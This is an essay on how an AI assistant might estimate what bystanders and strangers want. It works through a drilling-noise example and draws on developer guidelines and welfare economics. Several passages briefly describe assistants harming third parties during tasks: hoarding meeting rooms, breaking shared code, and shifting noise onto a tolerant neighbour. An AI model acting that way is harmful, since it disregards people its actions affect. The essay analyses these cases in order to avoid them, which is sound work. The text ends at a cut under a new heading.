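# Inferring the preferences of people who never interact with an assistant

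## The people an assistant affects but never meets

An AI assistant is a software system that advises a particular person, its user, or acts on that person's instructions, for instance by drafting letters, booking appointments or writing code. Most tasks it does for a user also affect other people, such as the recipient of a letter or someone else who wanted the last table at a restaurant. A bystander is a person whom the assistant's actions affect but who is not its user and never interacts with it. A stranger is a bystander about whom the assistant holds no personal data. If developers want an assistant to give bystanders' wishes some weight, it has to estimate what those wishes are without hearing from the bystanders themselves.

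The effects can be quite mundane. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular time slots, until the rest of the team can hardly find a time to meet. Nobody designed it to get in their way. Their other cases include a nurse's robot that obstructs a patient and a coding assistant whose changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work. One difficulty in preventing this, they note, is that the assistant often does not know the bystanders' objectives, which can vary widely. (Their definition of a bystander is a little wider: it would cover a colleague who talks to the assistant without being the person it is there to help.)

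An assistant learns about its user from her instructions, choices and corrections. She tells it to accept no meetings before ten, picks the aisle seat on four flights out of five, and deletes the exclamation marks from a drafted email. The assistant can use this evidence to build a preference model, which represents how much a person would mind or welcome different outcomes. The model may be an explicit table of numbers or just a tendency within a neural network. The assistant relies heavily on corrections, because they make a wrong guess easy to fix. If it books a meeting for nine, the user complains, and it books the next one for eleven.

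A bystander supplies none of this. Some bystanders leave traces, as when a user's device records their voices, but these aren't instructions, and the bystanders may not know they exist. The man upstairs whom the builders wake on Saturday doesn't know that an assistant chose the hour. If he complains, he complains to the user, who may not pass it on, so a wrong guess about him can go uncorrected indefinitely.

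When advanced AI assistants were still new, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) considered how assistants should treat people other than their users. Their report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, written largely at Google DeepMind, defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on behalf of a user, in line with that user's expectations. The definition mentions only the user, but they also argue that assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that designers should keep non-users in mind. They think the principles for doing so should come from fair deliberation across society and include laws, norms and ethical standards. This deliberation can set general rules, such as a city's quiet hours, but it cannot establish whether a particular neighbor was up all night with a fever.

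### The missing term

It helps to write down what an assistant that cares about bystanders would be trying to maximise. For each action *a* open to it, let U(*a*) be the benefit to the user. Let E₁(*a*), E₂(*a*) and so on be its estimates of the effect on each bystander, negative where the action does harm. Let *w* be the weight that bystanders get relative to the user. The assistant then picks the action with the highest value of

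V(*a*) = U(*a*) + *w* × [E₁(*a*) + E₂(*a*) + … + Eₙ(*a*)]

How large *w* should be is an ethical question. Whatever the answer, the assistant needs some way to obtain the E terms that *w* multiplies.

A designer who finds those estimates too speculative may want to drop the bracket and let the assistant maximise U(*a*) alone. This still involves a guess about bystanders, because it gives the same choices as entering a zero for each of them, or the same total for every option. The guess is that the people affected don't mind which option the assistant picks, which is reasonable for the font in a private diary but very odd for the use of a pneumatic drill. Dropping the bracket also produces the same behaviour as setting *w* to zero, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an assistant takes strangers to be indifferent or gives them no weight.

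Yang and colleagues mention an objective of this form, which adds a weighted term for the bystander to the user's term, but they deliberately study an assistant without the bystander term. In their simulations, such an assistant often reduced the bystander's influence over what happened next.

Some people will object to the addition itself, perhaps because they think no number of small savings for other people can outweigh a sick person's rest. That is a serious objection to using the formula as a complete ethics, but it does little to remove the need for estimates. Someone who replaces the sum with a rule against seriously harming third parties still has to judge how likely an action is to harm them, and how seriously.

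### The drilling example

A small domestic case gives the formula some numbers. A user asks her assistant to book builders who will drill into a wall of her flat. If they start at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and not later in the day, she saves 60 euros. Twelve neighbours, all strangers to the assistant, will hear the drill. Compared with a later start, a neighbour who is hardly bothered loses the equivalent of 2 euros. A neighbour who is badly affected loses 30: perhaps a night worker who got to bed at four, or someone who is ill. The assistant does not know who is which. A euro counts the same for everyone, so *w* is 1. (In life 60 euros may matter far more to one person than to another, and the example ignores this.)

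| Neighbours badly affected | Total loss to neighbours | Net result of starting at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 euros | +36 euros |
| 1 | 52 euros | +8 euros |
| 2 | 80 euros | −20 euros |
| 3 | 108 euros | −48 euros |
| 12 | 360 euros | −300 euros |

The early start is still narrowly worth it with one badly affected neighbour, but not with two. An assistant without the third-party term books 7 a.m. in every row because it implicitly treats the neighbours' loss as zero, though even in the top row they lose 24 euros between them. An assistant that assumes the worst about everybody puts the loss at 360 euros and refuses the early start even in a building where nobody much minds.

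The assistant needs to know only how many neighbours are badly affected, not which ones, because the noise reaches all twelve alike. Their identities would be useful if the assistant could help one of them in particular, such as by finding the night worker a quiet room elsewhere.

### Priors, expected values and updating

The assistant does not know the number either, so it has to work with probabilities. A prior is the probability one assigns to a possibility before seeing evidence about the case at hand. For now, suppose the assistant gives each neighbour an arbitrary 10 per cent chance of being badly affected.

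An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For one neighbour the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.80 euros, although no actual neighbour loses 4.80. For twelve it is 57.60, which makes the early start better by 2.40. If the prior probability of the 30-euro loss were 5 per cent instead of 10, the total would be 40.80, and at 20 per cent it would be 91.20. The break-even point is 3 in 28, just under 11 per cent, so the decision depends on a prior that the assistant has so far made up. These totals hold even if the neighbours' situations are linked, say because half the building works at the same hospital. Such links make both very bad and very good mornings more likely, but they don't change the average.

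Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. A hypothesis becomes more probable if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the larger the ratio of those two likelihoods, the greater the increase. Suppose the user mentions a note on one neighbour's door that asks couriers not to ring before noon, and that 40 per cent of badly affected people would put up such a note, against 4 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 neighbours like this one, 100 would be badly affected, and 40 of those would have a note. Of the remaining 900, 36 would have one. Badly affected people would therefore have 40 of the 76 notes, so the probability that this neighbour is badly affected rises from 10 per cent to about 53. The expected loss for that door rises from 4.80 to about 16.70 euros, which brings the total for the building to about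 69.50, and 7 a.m. is no longer worth it.

The doors without notes are also evidence. If the user has walked past all twelve doors and seen only the one note, the chance that each of the other eleven neighbours is badly affected falls from 10 per cent to about 6.5. Their combined expected loss drops from 52.80 to 42 euros, which brings the total to roughly 58.70 and makes the early start worthwhile again, by little more than a euro.

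The example deliberately uses numbers close to the threshold, but the fragility is real. The answer flipped twice because of two assumed figures, the 40 per cent and the 4 per cent. If those figures had described the user's own habits, her corrections over the next few weeks would have exposed a bad assumption, but the assistant will get no such corrections from the neighbours.

### What developers ask of their assistants

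Leading developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and two of the best known give some consideration to people other than the user. One is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company intends for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests count but who have no authority to instruct it. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users.

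Some of the other people Claude affects are present in the conversation and can object. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. For people further off, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but will not break the safety codes that protect others. A contractor with a safety code does not have to estimate what passers-by would mind, because whoever wrote the code already did. In the drilling example, local rules allow drilling at seven on a Saturday, but nobody has estimated what the twelve neighbours would mind.

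Anthropic also lists considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, including its probability, its severity and reversibility, the number of people affected, whether anyone consented, and how vulnerable those people are. Most of these have a counterpart in the drilling example: 10 per cent, 30 euros, twelve neighbours, no consent, and possibly someone ill. The list therefore comes close to specifying the E terms, but Anthropic leaves estimating their values to Claude's judgement.

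The guidance is much more detailed for principals. Claude should attend to what they immediately want, the goals behind the request, and the unstated standards a good answer would meet, and it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The chapters on helpfulness and on avoiding harm contain no equivalent procedure for third parties, whom Claude usually cannot ask. The closest is an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and looks for the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic intends this as a way to think about who might be asking, but the method doesn't depend on the people being users. An assistant could also imagine 1,000 staircases with twelve neighbours each and look for the starting time that would be best across all of them, though it would still need to know how many of the neighbours work nights.

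Claude also can't default to the most pessimistic estimate. Anthropic considers it a failure to refuse a reasonable request by citing possible but highly unlikely harms, and says an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. In arguing for caution about independent action, Anthropic points out that Claude's errors can repeat across many conversations and become harder to correct. A bad prior about neighbours would be such an error, because every copy of the assistant would apply it in every building.

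OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), starts from a higher threshold. One of its three goals is to keep OpenAI's models from causing serious harm "to users or others", and a companion piece, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, repeats it. A bad Saturday morning is probably not serious harm in the intended sense. The principles that OpenAI added in September 2025 for assistants that act in the world come closer to covering it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an assistant should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. It should also limit its side effects by preferring reversible actions, minimising and disclosing irreversible ones, and causing as little disruption as possible.

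The neighbours are not party to the agreement about scope, but a preference for minimal disruption protects them. Applying that preference requires assumptions about what they want. Ranking a 7 a.m. start as more disruptive than an 11 a.m. start, for instance, assumes something about when people sleep. In a building where schedules vary more than in the example, a nurse who gets home at 9 a.m. would much prefer the drilling to be over by then. OpenAI's summaries of its four updates between September 2025 and August 2026 contain no method for estimating such preferences. The latest, of August 18, 2026, mainly concerns teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and candour about the assistant's capabilities and limits.

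This may be less of an omission than it looks. Anthropic says it prefers cultivated judgement to fixed procedures, and a language model already knows something about what annoys people because they write about it so much. Asked about drilling at seven on a Saturday morning, a current model would probably mention the neighbours unprompted. It is harder to judge how likely they are to object, and that judgement contains a prior even if nobody has written it down. An assistant that puts the chance at 5 per cent books the builders for seven, one that puts it at 20 per cent books them for later, and a user who sees only the finished booking cannot tell what the assistant assumed.

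## What to estimate: preferences, interests or accepted norms

The 30 euros assigned to a badly affected neighbour's loss in the drilling example could represent what he would pay to stay asleep, the harm that losing a morning's sleep does to almost anyone, or the compensation that people in the building would consider fair. These amounts may be similar for a tired night worker but can differ widely for someone with unusual wishes, so a designer has to decide which one the assistant should estimate before it looks for evidence.

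### What the neighbour wants

The most obvious candidate is the neighbour's own preferences, because people differ and the assistant has no authority to judge how strangers should live. In *The Status of Well-Being*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1996) finds the same thought behind theories of social choice, which concern how a group should decide based on what its members want. These theories treat individual preferences as sovereign because second-guessing them would be paternalistic.

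Preferences also show up in choices, which makes them easier to study than most mental states. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use for this, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

where utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome, and β is a number for how reliably she picks what she wants. With β at zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Suppose a neighbour could escape the drill by spending the night at his sister's, for 20 euros in train fares, and stays at home. An assistant using this model would lower its estimate of how much he minds the noise. It would be wrong to do so if he simply hadn't heard about the drilling.

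That mistake shows that "what he wants" is ambiguous. Suppose the wall is old and the dust may contain asbestos. A neighbour who doesn't know this prefers to leave his window open. If he knew, he would probably prefer to shut it. Philosophers call this his informed desire, the one he would have if he fully understood the matter and made no errors of reasoning. But even if he knows and still leaves the window open, the dust is bad for him by any standard that doesn't depend entirely on his desires.

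Scanlon sees problems with using either actual or informed desires to explain how well someone's life is going. People can want almost anything, including that a distant star have a certain chemical composition, and it would be odd to say that their lives go better if it does. Full information removes some of these desires but leaves others. A man may admire a woman he has no connection with and, knowing all about her, want her struggles to succeed, yet her success doesn't improve his life. Informed desires also seem to explain little about why something is good for a person. If someone would want to learn French once he appreciated what it would bring him, his reason to learn it is the enjoyment and other benefits, and the desire he would have adds nothing to them.

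This excessive breadth is a practical problem for an assistant. A neighbour may want nobody in the building to own a drill, even while he is away on holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include their moral views and concern for others. The E terms in the formula for the drilling example should be based on welfare preferences. Otherwise, if a woman on the second floor minds the drill mainly because it will wake the baby on the third, the assistant counts the harm to the baby twice.

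Scanlon suggests that success in a person's rational aims is part of her well-being. In the version he prefers, these are aims she actually has, provided nothing about them gives her good reason to drop them. A star's composition can therefore affect the well-being of an astronomer who has spent her career on a theory about it. This is an attractive way to separate a person's central concerns from her passing wishes, but a stranger's aims are harder to observe than habits such as his bedtime, and the assistant would have to judge whether those aims were rational.

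An assistant could easily abuse that judgement by reasoning that the student on the first floor sleeps too much and an early start would do him good. A parent might have some standing to act on such a view, but a neighbour's assistant has very little. Scanlon similarly suggests that whether friends and family should promote our well-being, or help us do what we have reason to do even if it leaves us somewhat worse off, may depend on their relationship to us.

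### What nearly everyone needs

Scanlon (1975) argued in *Preference and urgency* that the strength of a person's preference is a poor guide to the strength of their claim on other people. His example is a man willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It doesn't follow that others have as much reason to help him build the monument as to help him get enough to eat.

Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests solely on their preferences, and objective otherwise. A subjective standard would rank the monument as at least as urgent as the food. Most people find that hard to accept, and in practice they seem to use objective standards. Scanlon was less confident that they could justify doing so, and thought the available reasons were inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, food might count as urgent because people may fairly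 ask others for it, while they may fairly ask for it because it counts as urgent.

The best-known list of this sort comes from the philosopher John Rawls. His primary social goods are income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect. These goods are useful to people whatever their aims, so anyone distributing them doesn't need to consider those aims. A comparable list for the drilling example might contain sleep, health, a usable home, and enough warning to plan the day.

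Such a list leaves out a great deal. Scanlon points out in the 1996 lecture that Rawls meant his goods to measure only what basic social institutions are responsible for providing. Two people can have equal shares of these goods while one has a much happier and more successful life. An assistant that estimates shared interests will therefore, by design, miss much of what its neighbours care about.

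One argument for accepting that loss comes from the theory of government. Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that most benefits everyone concerned, as a guide for public officials. He wants officials to promote people's interests, meaning resources and basic capabilities that are useful to people whatever their goals. He argues that preferences are idiosyncratic, while basic interests are fairly standard within a society at a given time, at least if we describe them generally enough.

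Officials also have little choice, according to Goodin, because they know averages and aggregates rather than individuals. A legislator who makes seat belts compulsory can be confident that belts will save more lives than they take, but she cannot know which driver will die in a burning car because his belt kept him from being thrown clear. She also has to write rules that treat people more alike than she would if she knew everything about them.

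An assistant can remedy its ignorance about individuals more easily than a legislator can. It could read the names on twelve doorbells, search for them online, and discover that the man on the third floor posts about his night shifts. Leaving aside the man's privacy, Goodin's argument from ignorance weakens as the assistant becomes able to find out more. But what it learns may be of limited use when one decision affects many people. One starting time for drilling has to serve all twelve neighbours, just as one law has to serve everyone it covers. When the assistant writes a letter to one person, it can adapt every sentence to him, so it has much less reason to rely on averages.

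Goodin's second argument, which doesn't depend on ignorance, is that people can predict general rules and plan around them. A night worker who knows that nobody in the building drills before nine can arrange his sleep around that rule, but not around an assistant that works out afresh each Saturday, from whatever it has found online, how much he in particular would suffer. The argument applies well to assistants, since one whose copies all decide alike is in effect setting a policy.

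Another part of the case does not carry over to assistants. Officials must be impartial, as Goodin says, but an assistant's job is to favour its user. If the assistant also decides which interests count as basic, it may choose a list that suits her, so someone else should write the list.

### What the neighbours would accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They dispute four assumptions: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful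 evidence of what people value but the wrong target for AI systems.

Aggregation has a well-known mathematical argument behind it, from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers *x* to *y* whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

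U(*x*) = w₁U₁(*x*) + w₂U₂(*x*) + … + wₙUₙ(*x*)

The formula for the drilling example has this form, with a weight of 1 for the user and *w* for each neighbour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational people need not satisfy the axioms, because some of their values may resist being traded off against each other. They add that utility theory alone can't justify comparing one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi himself addressed this by postulating that people are fundamentally similar. Stating everyone's loss in euros, as the drilling example does, only hides this difficulty.

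Under agreed norms, an assistant pursues its user's interests within limits that protect everyone else. This should require much less information than inferring a large number of preferences, because the assistant only has to learn a limited set of constraints. House rules against drilling before nine, for example, would limit the assistant as a safety code limits a contractor.

Often there is no such rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then work out what norms the affected people would agree to if they could bargain, and act as though they had agreed. This approach draws on virtual bargaining, an idea they take from the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater, among others. It also saves the time and trouble of real negotiations.

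The drilling example shows how much that procedure has to assume. With one badly affected neighbour, the early start saves the user 60 euros and costs the neighbours 52 in total. If they are entitled to quiet, she could bargain with them and pay, say, 55 euros to let the builders in at seven, which could leave everyone content. A virtual bargain involves no actual payment, so an assistant that books seven o'clock because the neighbours *would* have agreed leaves them 52 euros worse off. The imagined bargain also depends on who starts with which rights, since the user owes the neighbours nothing if she is entitled to drill at seven.

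The assistant also needed the figure of 52 euros to simulate the bargain. Relying on existing norms does reduce the information an assistant needs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim. Hypothetical norms lack most of that advantage, because predicting what people would agree to requires some idea of what each of them stands to lose.

Opinions differ on what would make such an agreement fair. One view requires only that everybody gain relative to a fair starting position, while Scanlon's later contractualism requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward the more demanding view but don't work it out, and they present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive case. They also note that existing methods for finding agreement through language models suit one type of AI system and still lack a general theory. They say a failure to agree matters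 little when a system places few burdens on outsiders. That doesn't settle the matter for the neighbours, because the burdens on outsiders are the reason to estimate anything about them.

### A neighbour who needs a silent Saturday

Suppose one of the twelve neighbours keeps Saturday as a religious day of rest, and drilling at any hour spoils it for him. Moving the start from seven to eleven wouldn't help him, so his observance doesn't affect the choice between those two times. It does matter if the assistant considers a different day. Suppose the builders could come on Monday at eleven, which would cost the user 40 euros more than a late start on Saturday. The other neighbours don't care which day it is, but this one would pay 300 euros to keep his Saturday quiet.

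If the assistant aims to satisfy preferences and knows about him, it books Monday. If all twelve are strangers, and each has a probability *p* of being such a person, the expected loss from drilling on Saturday is 12 × 300 × *p*, or 3,600*p* euros. Monday is better if *p* is above 1 in 90. If his wish were worth 3,000 euros to him, the threshold would be 1 in 900. The estimate therefore depends heavily on rare people with very strong wishes, and the assistant is likely to know least about them. Some strong wishes may cancel out, for instance if a woman upstairs records audiobooks on Mondays. But religious days of rest cluster on Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

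There may also be no real figure of 300 euros, since a devout man might say that no amount of money would make up for a broken day of rest. It would help to know whether he would still mind the drilling if he were away for the weekend. If not, his wish concerns his own day. Otherwise, part of it is about how his neighbours should live, and that part doesn't belong among his welfare preferences.

An assistant that estimates shared interests will probably choose Saturday at eleven, when few people are asleep. The neighbour's wish for silence on one particular day looks rather like the wish for a monument, because he values it enormously and most people don't need it. But unlike the man with the monument, who wants others to contribute to his project, the neighbour only wants them not to disrupt his. Liberties are also on Rawls's list, and a person of any faith has an interest in being able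 to practise it at home. The assistant could describe the neighbour's wish as an unusual one for silence on Saturdays or as a nearly universal one for religious practice. The result therefore depends on Goodin's proviso about describing interests generally enough, and it is not obvious how general a description the assistant should use.

Norms also support more than one answer. A majority of the building would probably allow drilling at eleven on Saturday, since it wouldn't affect most of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that majorities can overlook harms that fall on a few. They mention giving priority to the people most affected and, in cases of serious disagreement, even giving all the weight to whoever objects most. That would give the neighbour the Monday he wants, but it would also let a man who objects to drilling on every day of the week block it altogether.

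A rule that people of different faiths could all accept is likely to be more modest. The user would post a notice a few days ahead, and move the work if someone has a serious reason and moving it is easy. This handles the Saturday neighbour better than estimating his preferences or interests, because he can tell the user about his objection himself and the assistant doesn't have to guess anyone's religion.

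### Which target for which decision

A reasonable rule of thumb is to start with accepted norms. If an existing rule clearly covers the case, and the people it burdens had a say in it or would have little reason to reject it, following it is easier and more predictable than estimating how people feel. Rules that outsiders imposed on a minority deserve less deference.

When no rule settles a choice that affects many strangers at once or could hurt someone badly, it is better to estimate people's shared interests than their individual preferences. An assistant can estimate how losing a night's sleep affects people far more reliably than it can estimate how devoted they are to something.

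Preferences are suitable to estimate when a decision affects one or two people about whom the assistant has real evidence, especially when the right choice depends on individual differences, such as what to cook for a guest or how to word a letter of condolence. A strong wish that someone has made known should also override the general estimate when meeting it costs the user little, as with the 40 euros for Monday. If the assistant can't estimate preferences, interests or accepted norms with much confidence, it can at least favour choices that leave people's options open.

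## Default assumptions when nothing is known

An assistant often has to act before it knows anything about the strangers it will affect, so it applies a default prior to all of them. In the drilling example, five defaults that a designer might pick lead to very different totals.

| Default assumption about the twelve neighbours | Estimated total loss | Choice, given a saving of 60 euros |
|---|---|---|
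| Nobody minds at all | 0 euros | 7 a.m. |
| Everybody is like the most common neighbour | 24 euros | 7 a.m. |
| 10 per cent are badly affected | 57.60 euros | 7 a.m., by 2.40 euros |
| 20 per cent are badly affected | 91.20 euros | Later |
| Everybody is badly affected | 360 euros | Later |

If *p* is the share of badly affected neighbours, the expected loss is

12 × [2 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p*] = 24 + 336*p*

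Setting this equal to 60 gives *p* = 36/336, which is the earlier break-even point of 3 in 28, or about 10.7 per cent. Calculating per neighbour gives the same figure. The saving is 5 euros each, and each neighbour loses 2 euros in any case, which leaves 3 euros to cover the risk of losing another 28. In a building with six neighbours, the saving would be 10 euros each, and the threshold would rise to almost 29 per cent. With thirty neighbours, it would be 2 euros each, and the early start could at best break even. Whether the choice of default changes the decision therefore depends on the number of neighbours.

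Both extreme defaults are poor estimates of what the neighbours will lose. Zero is too low even for a building where nobody is badly affected. The other extreme, 360 euros, assumes that all twelve neighbours are badly affected, and the probability of that is one in a trillion if each independently has a 10 per cent chance. An artificial agent may have reasons to plan for the worst case, but that is a policy about risk and does not make 360 euros a better estimate.

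Assuming that every neighbour is like the most common one underestimates the average loss, even though it is right about most people. If 10 per cent are badly affected, an assistant that assumes "hardly bothered" is right about the other 90 per cent, but it puts the average loss at 2 euros instead of 4.80 because most of the expected loss comes from the few people it gets wrong. As the badly affected share rises from zero to 49 per cent, the estimate stays at 24 euros because the most common neighbour still hardly minds, while the expected loss climbs to almost 189. For every share between 10.7 and 50 per cent, the assistant makes the wrong choice.

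Guessing the most common answer works well when a mistake in either direction does about the same harm, as with whether a guest takes sugar in his tea. It works badly for nut allergies, because wrongly assuming a guest has no allergy is far more dangerous than wrongly assuming he has one.

### Lerner's case for treating strangers alike

Even an assistant that knows the right share can't tell which neighbours belong to it. The economist Abba Lerner considered a similar kind of ignorance in *The Economics of Control* (1944). He asked how a society should divide its income to get the greatest total satisfaction when it cannot find out who enjoys money more, and concluded that it should divide it equally.

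Milton Friedman (1947), who reviewed the book in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, picked out five premises that the conclusion needs:

1. It makes sense to say that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and to add them up.
2. Each person's satisfaction depends only on their own income.
3. When incomes are unequal, the size of a person's income is unrelated to their capacity to enjoy it.
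4. Each extra unit of income gives a person less additional satisfaction than the one before.
5. The total amount of income doesn't depend on how society divides it.

Lerner knew that the last premise is false, because equal incomes weaken the incentive to produce, and he accepted the need for a compromise between equality and incentives. He defended the third by appealing to "equal ignorance". If nobody knows who enjoys money more, a move away from equal shares is as likely to favour the right person as the wrong one. But because extra income matters less the more someone has, the loss from favouring the wrong person is greater than the gain from favouring the right one.

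Suppose two people share 10 units. One gets a satisfaction of √*x* from *x* units and the other gets 2√*x*, but nobody knows which is which. If each receives 5, the total satisfaction is √5 + 2√5, or about 6.71, either way. If one receives 8 and the other 2, the total is about 7.07 when the larger share goes to the person with 2√*x*, and about 5.66 when it goes to the other. If both cases are equally likely, the expected total is about 6.36, so the equal split is better. The 8–2 split is better only if someone is more than about 74 per cent sure which person gets 2√*x*.

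A weaker suspicion justifies a smaller departure from an equal split. At 60 per cent confidence, the best split is roughly 5.7 to 4.3, which raises the expected total by only about 0.015. Treating people alike is therefore a robust default in this example, because ignoring faint evidence about individuals reduces the expected total very little.

Friedman showed that the argument does not need to assume equal ignorance, provided income is in fact unrelated to the capacity for enjoyment. If people are sorted into classes with identical capacities, the average income is the same in every class. Within a class, an equal division is best, because moving a unit of income from a richer member to a poorer one adds more satisfaction than it takes away. Since the classes have the same average, dividing income equally within each one gives everyone the same income.

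Friedman's main objection is about what happens once people's capacities for enjoyment are known. In the two-person case, the 8–2 split maximizes total satisfaction if we know who is who, so Lerner's reasoning would then give four times as much to the person who already gets more out of each unit. Friedman imagined that a technique for measuring this capacity showed a hundred Americans to be such efficient "pleasure machines" that each should have ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He doubted that Lerner would accept this, and took this as a sign that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

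The objection becomes more pressing as an assistant learns more. If an assistant that minimises total loss learns that the man on the second floor is unusually good at putting up with things, it will send whatever noise it can in his direction for as long as he puts up with it.

Amartya Sen's *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973) partly meets this worry by extending Lerner's result. Stewart (2021) explains in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* that Sen no longer required social welfare to be a simple sum. It can be any measure that rises with each person's satisfaction, treats everyone symmetrically, and is concave, which means that the value of the average of two situations is never lower than the average of their values. A measure that gives extra weight to people who are badly off can meet these conditions, and someone using it need not give nearly everything to the pleasure machines,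 even with full information.

The proof uses the averaging property. For any unequal set of shares, the equal division is the average of all the ways of handing them out, so if those ways are equally probable, its social welfare is at least as high as their expected welfare. Sen also proved a version without probabilities. If any person might have any of the satisfaction functions, and none of them falls without limit, the equal division has the best worst case. In the example, it guarantees 6.71, while the 8–2 split guarantees 5.66.

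Several economists rejected the step from ignorance to equal probabilities. Stewart quotes I. M. D. Little's remark that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." Stewart tests Lerner's conclusion by representing ignorance as the set of all possible probabilities, with none of them favoured. In his example, two people share 100 dollars, and one gets a satisfaction of *x* from *x* dollars while the other gets √*x*. An equal split gives a total satisfaction of about 57 for certain. A split of 99.75 to 0.25 gives either 100.25 or about 10.24, depending on who receives the larger share. A cautious rule, which ranks splits by their lowest expected total across all the probabilities, selects the equal split, and an optimistic rule rejects it. Several rules in between permit both. Contrary to Little's remark, something does follow from ignorance, but how much depends on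 the decision rule.

Lerner's result has a more basic limitation when applied to the drilling example. Lerner's planner knows which satisfaction functions exist, but not which person has each one. The assistant doesn't know whether the building has no night workers or four, and the choice of starting time depends on that number.

Lerner's argument does help when the assistant can divide a burden. Suppose the builders can drill for ten minutes beside one bedroom, or for five minutes beside each of two. If each minute of noise is more annoying than the last, sharing the noise is best. But if the first minute wakes a sleeper and the other nine add little, sharing it wakes two people instead of one. The counterpart of Lerner's fourth premise then fails, and equal treatment does more harm. The assistant could still be even-handed by tossing a coin to choose the bedroom. Stewart discusses a similar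 case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which only one of two people can receive an indivisible good. A lottery gives both a chance at it, while awarding it outright to one of them doesn't.

### The similarity postulate

The 30-euro loss also needs a justification. Even if the assistant knew that a neighbour had got to bed at four, it would have to judge how bad the drill is for him compared with what 60 euros is worth to the user. Harsanyi meant his similarity postulate to make such comparisons possible. He assumed that people are fundamentally similar, so that different people have similar feelings about the same situation after allowing for their tastes, education, health and so on. He defended the postulate in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*.

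Harsanyi (2008) puts the idea into symbols in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The utility that person *i* gets from a position A is

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a list of the personal characteristics that explain how *i* differs from other people, and V stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. If everyone had the same characteristics, each of us could find out how a stranger feels by imagining ourselves in his place. As it is, we know little about V, and Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially about people whose culture and social background are very different from our own. He also allows that some comparisons may be beyond us. If a group claims to take great pleasure in a kind of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or deceive themselves. A designer with no religious life might have the same trouble with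 the neighbour who needs a silent Saturday.

Harsanyi admits that nobody can test the postulate directly, because nobody has access to another person's feelings. He compares it to the preference for simple hypotheses, which scientists also can't derive from observation. If two people behave exactly alike, it would be arbitrary to suppose a hidden difference between them. He adds that we already rely on the postulate when we assume that other people are conscious, and that it is illogical to accept it there but reject it when comparing how strong their feelings are.

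The obvious objection to this postulate is that it assumes what is in doubt. Rossi (2006) develops this objection in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*. Suppose we measure two people's preferences on a scale from 0, for the option each likes least, to 1, for the option each likes best, and both give some option 0.5. Their choices are equally consistent with their feelings being the same strength and with one person's being ten times stronger. Using their faces and words as further evidence requires the same postulate, because a grimace shows how strong a feeling is only if the same grimace goes with the same feeling in both people.

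Rossi also denies that the postulate can be justified in the same way as simplicity. The strength of a man's preferences helps explain what he does, but the fact that they are comparable with his neighbour's causes nothing, so a theory that leaves it out explains his behaviour equally well and is no more complicated. Gandjour (2024) recounts in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that Rossi later defended a similar principle, arguing that we can interpret other people's behaviour only if we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour replies that a utilitarian also has to compare people in different circumstances, on a scale that shows how far one person's gain makes up for another's loss. The drilling decision requires such a comparison, because the user is saving money while the neighbour is losing sleep.

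Harsanyi's appeal to consciousness seems too quick. We can be certain that the man upstairs suffers when the drill wakes him without knowing whether he suffers twice as much as the woman next door. But an assistant may not need Harsanyi's similarity postulate to be true. If people differ in how intensely they feel, but nothing indicates who feels more, then each neighbour's expected intensity is the same, and the assistant should act as if they all felt equally strongly. This argument relies on Lerner's assumption of equal ignorance and his premise that comparisons between people make sense. Someone who thinks those comparisons are meaningless will reject the argument, but will still have to decide when the builders should come.

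### Projecting from oneself

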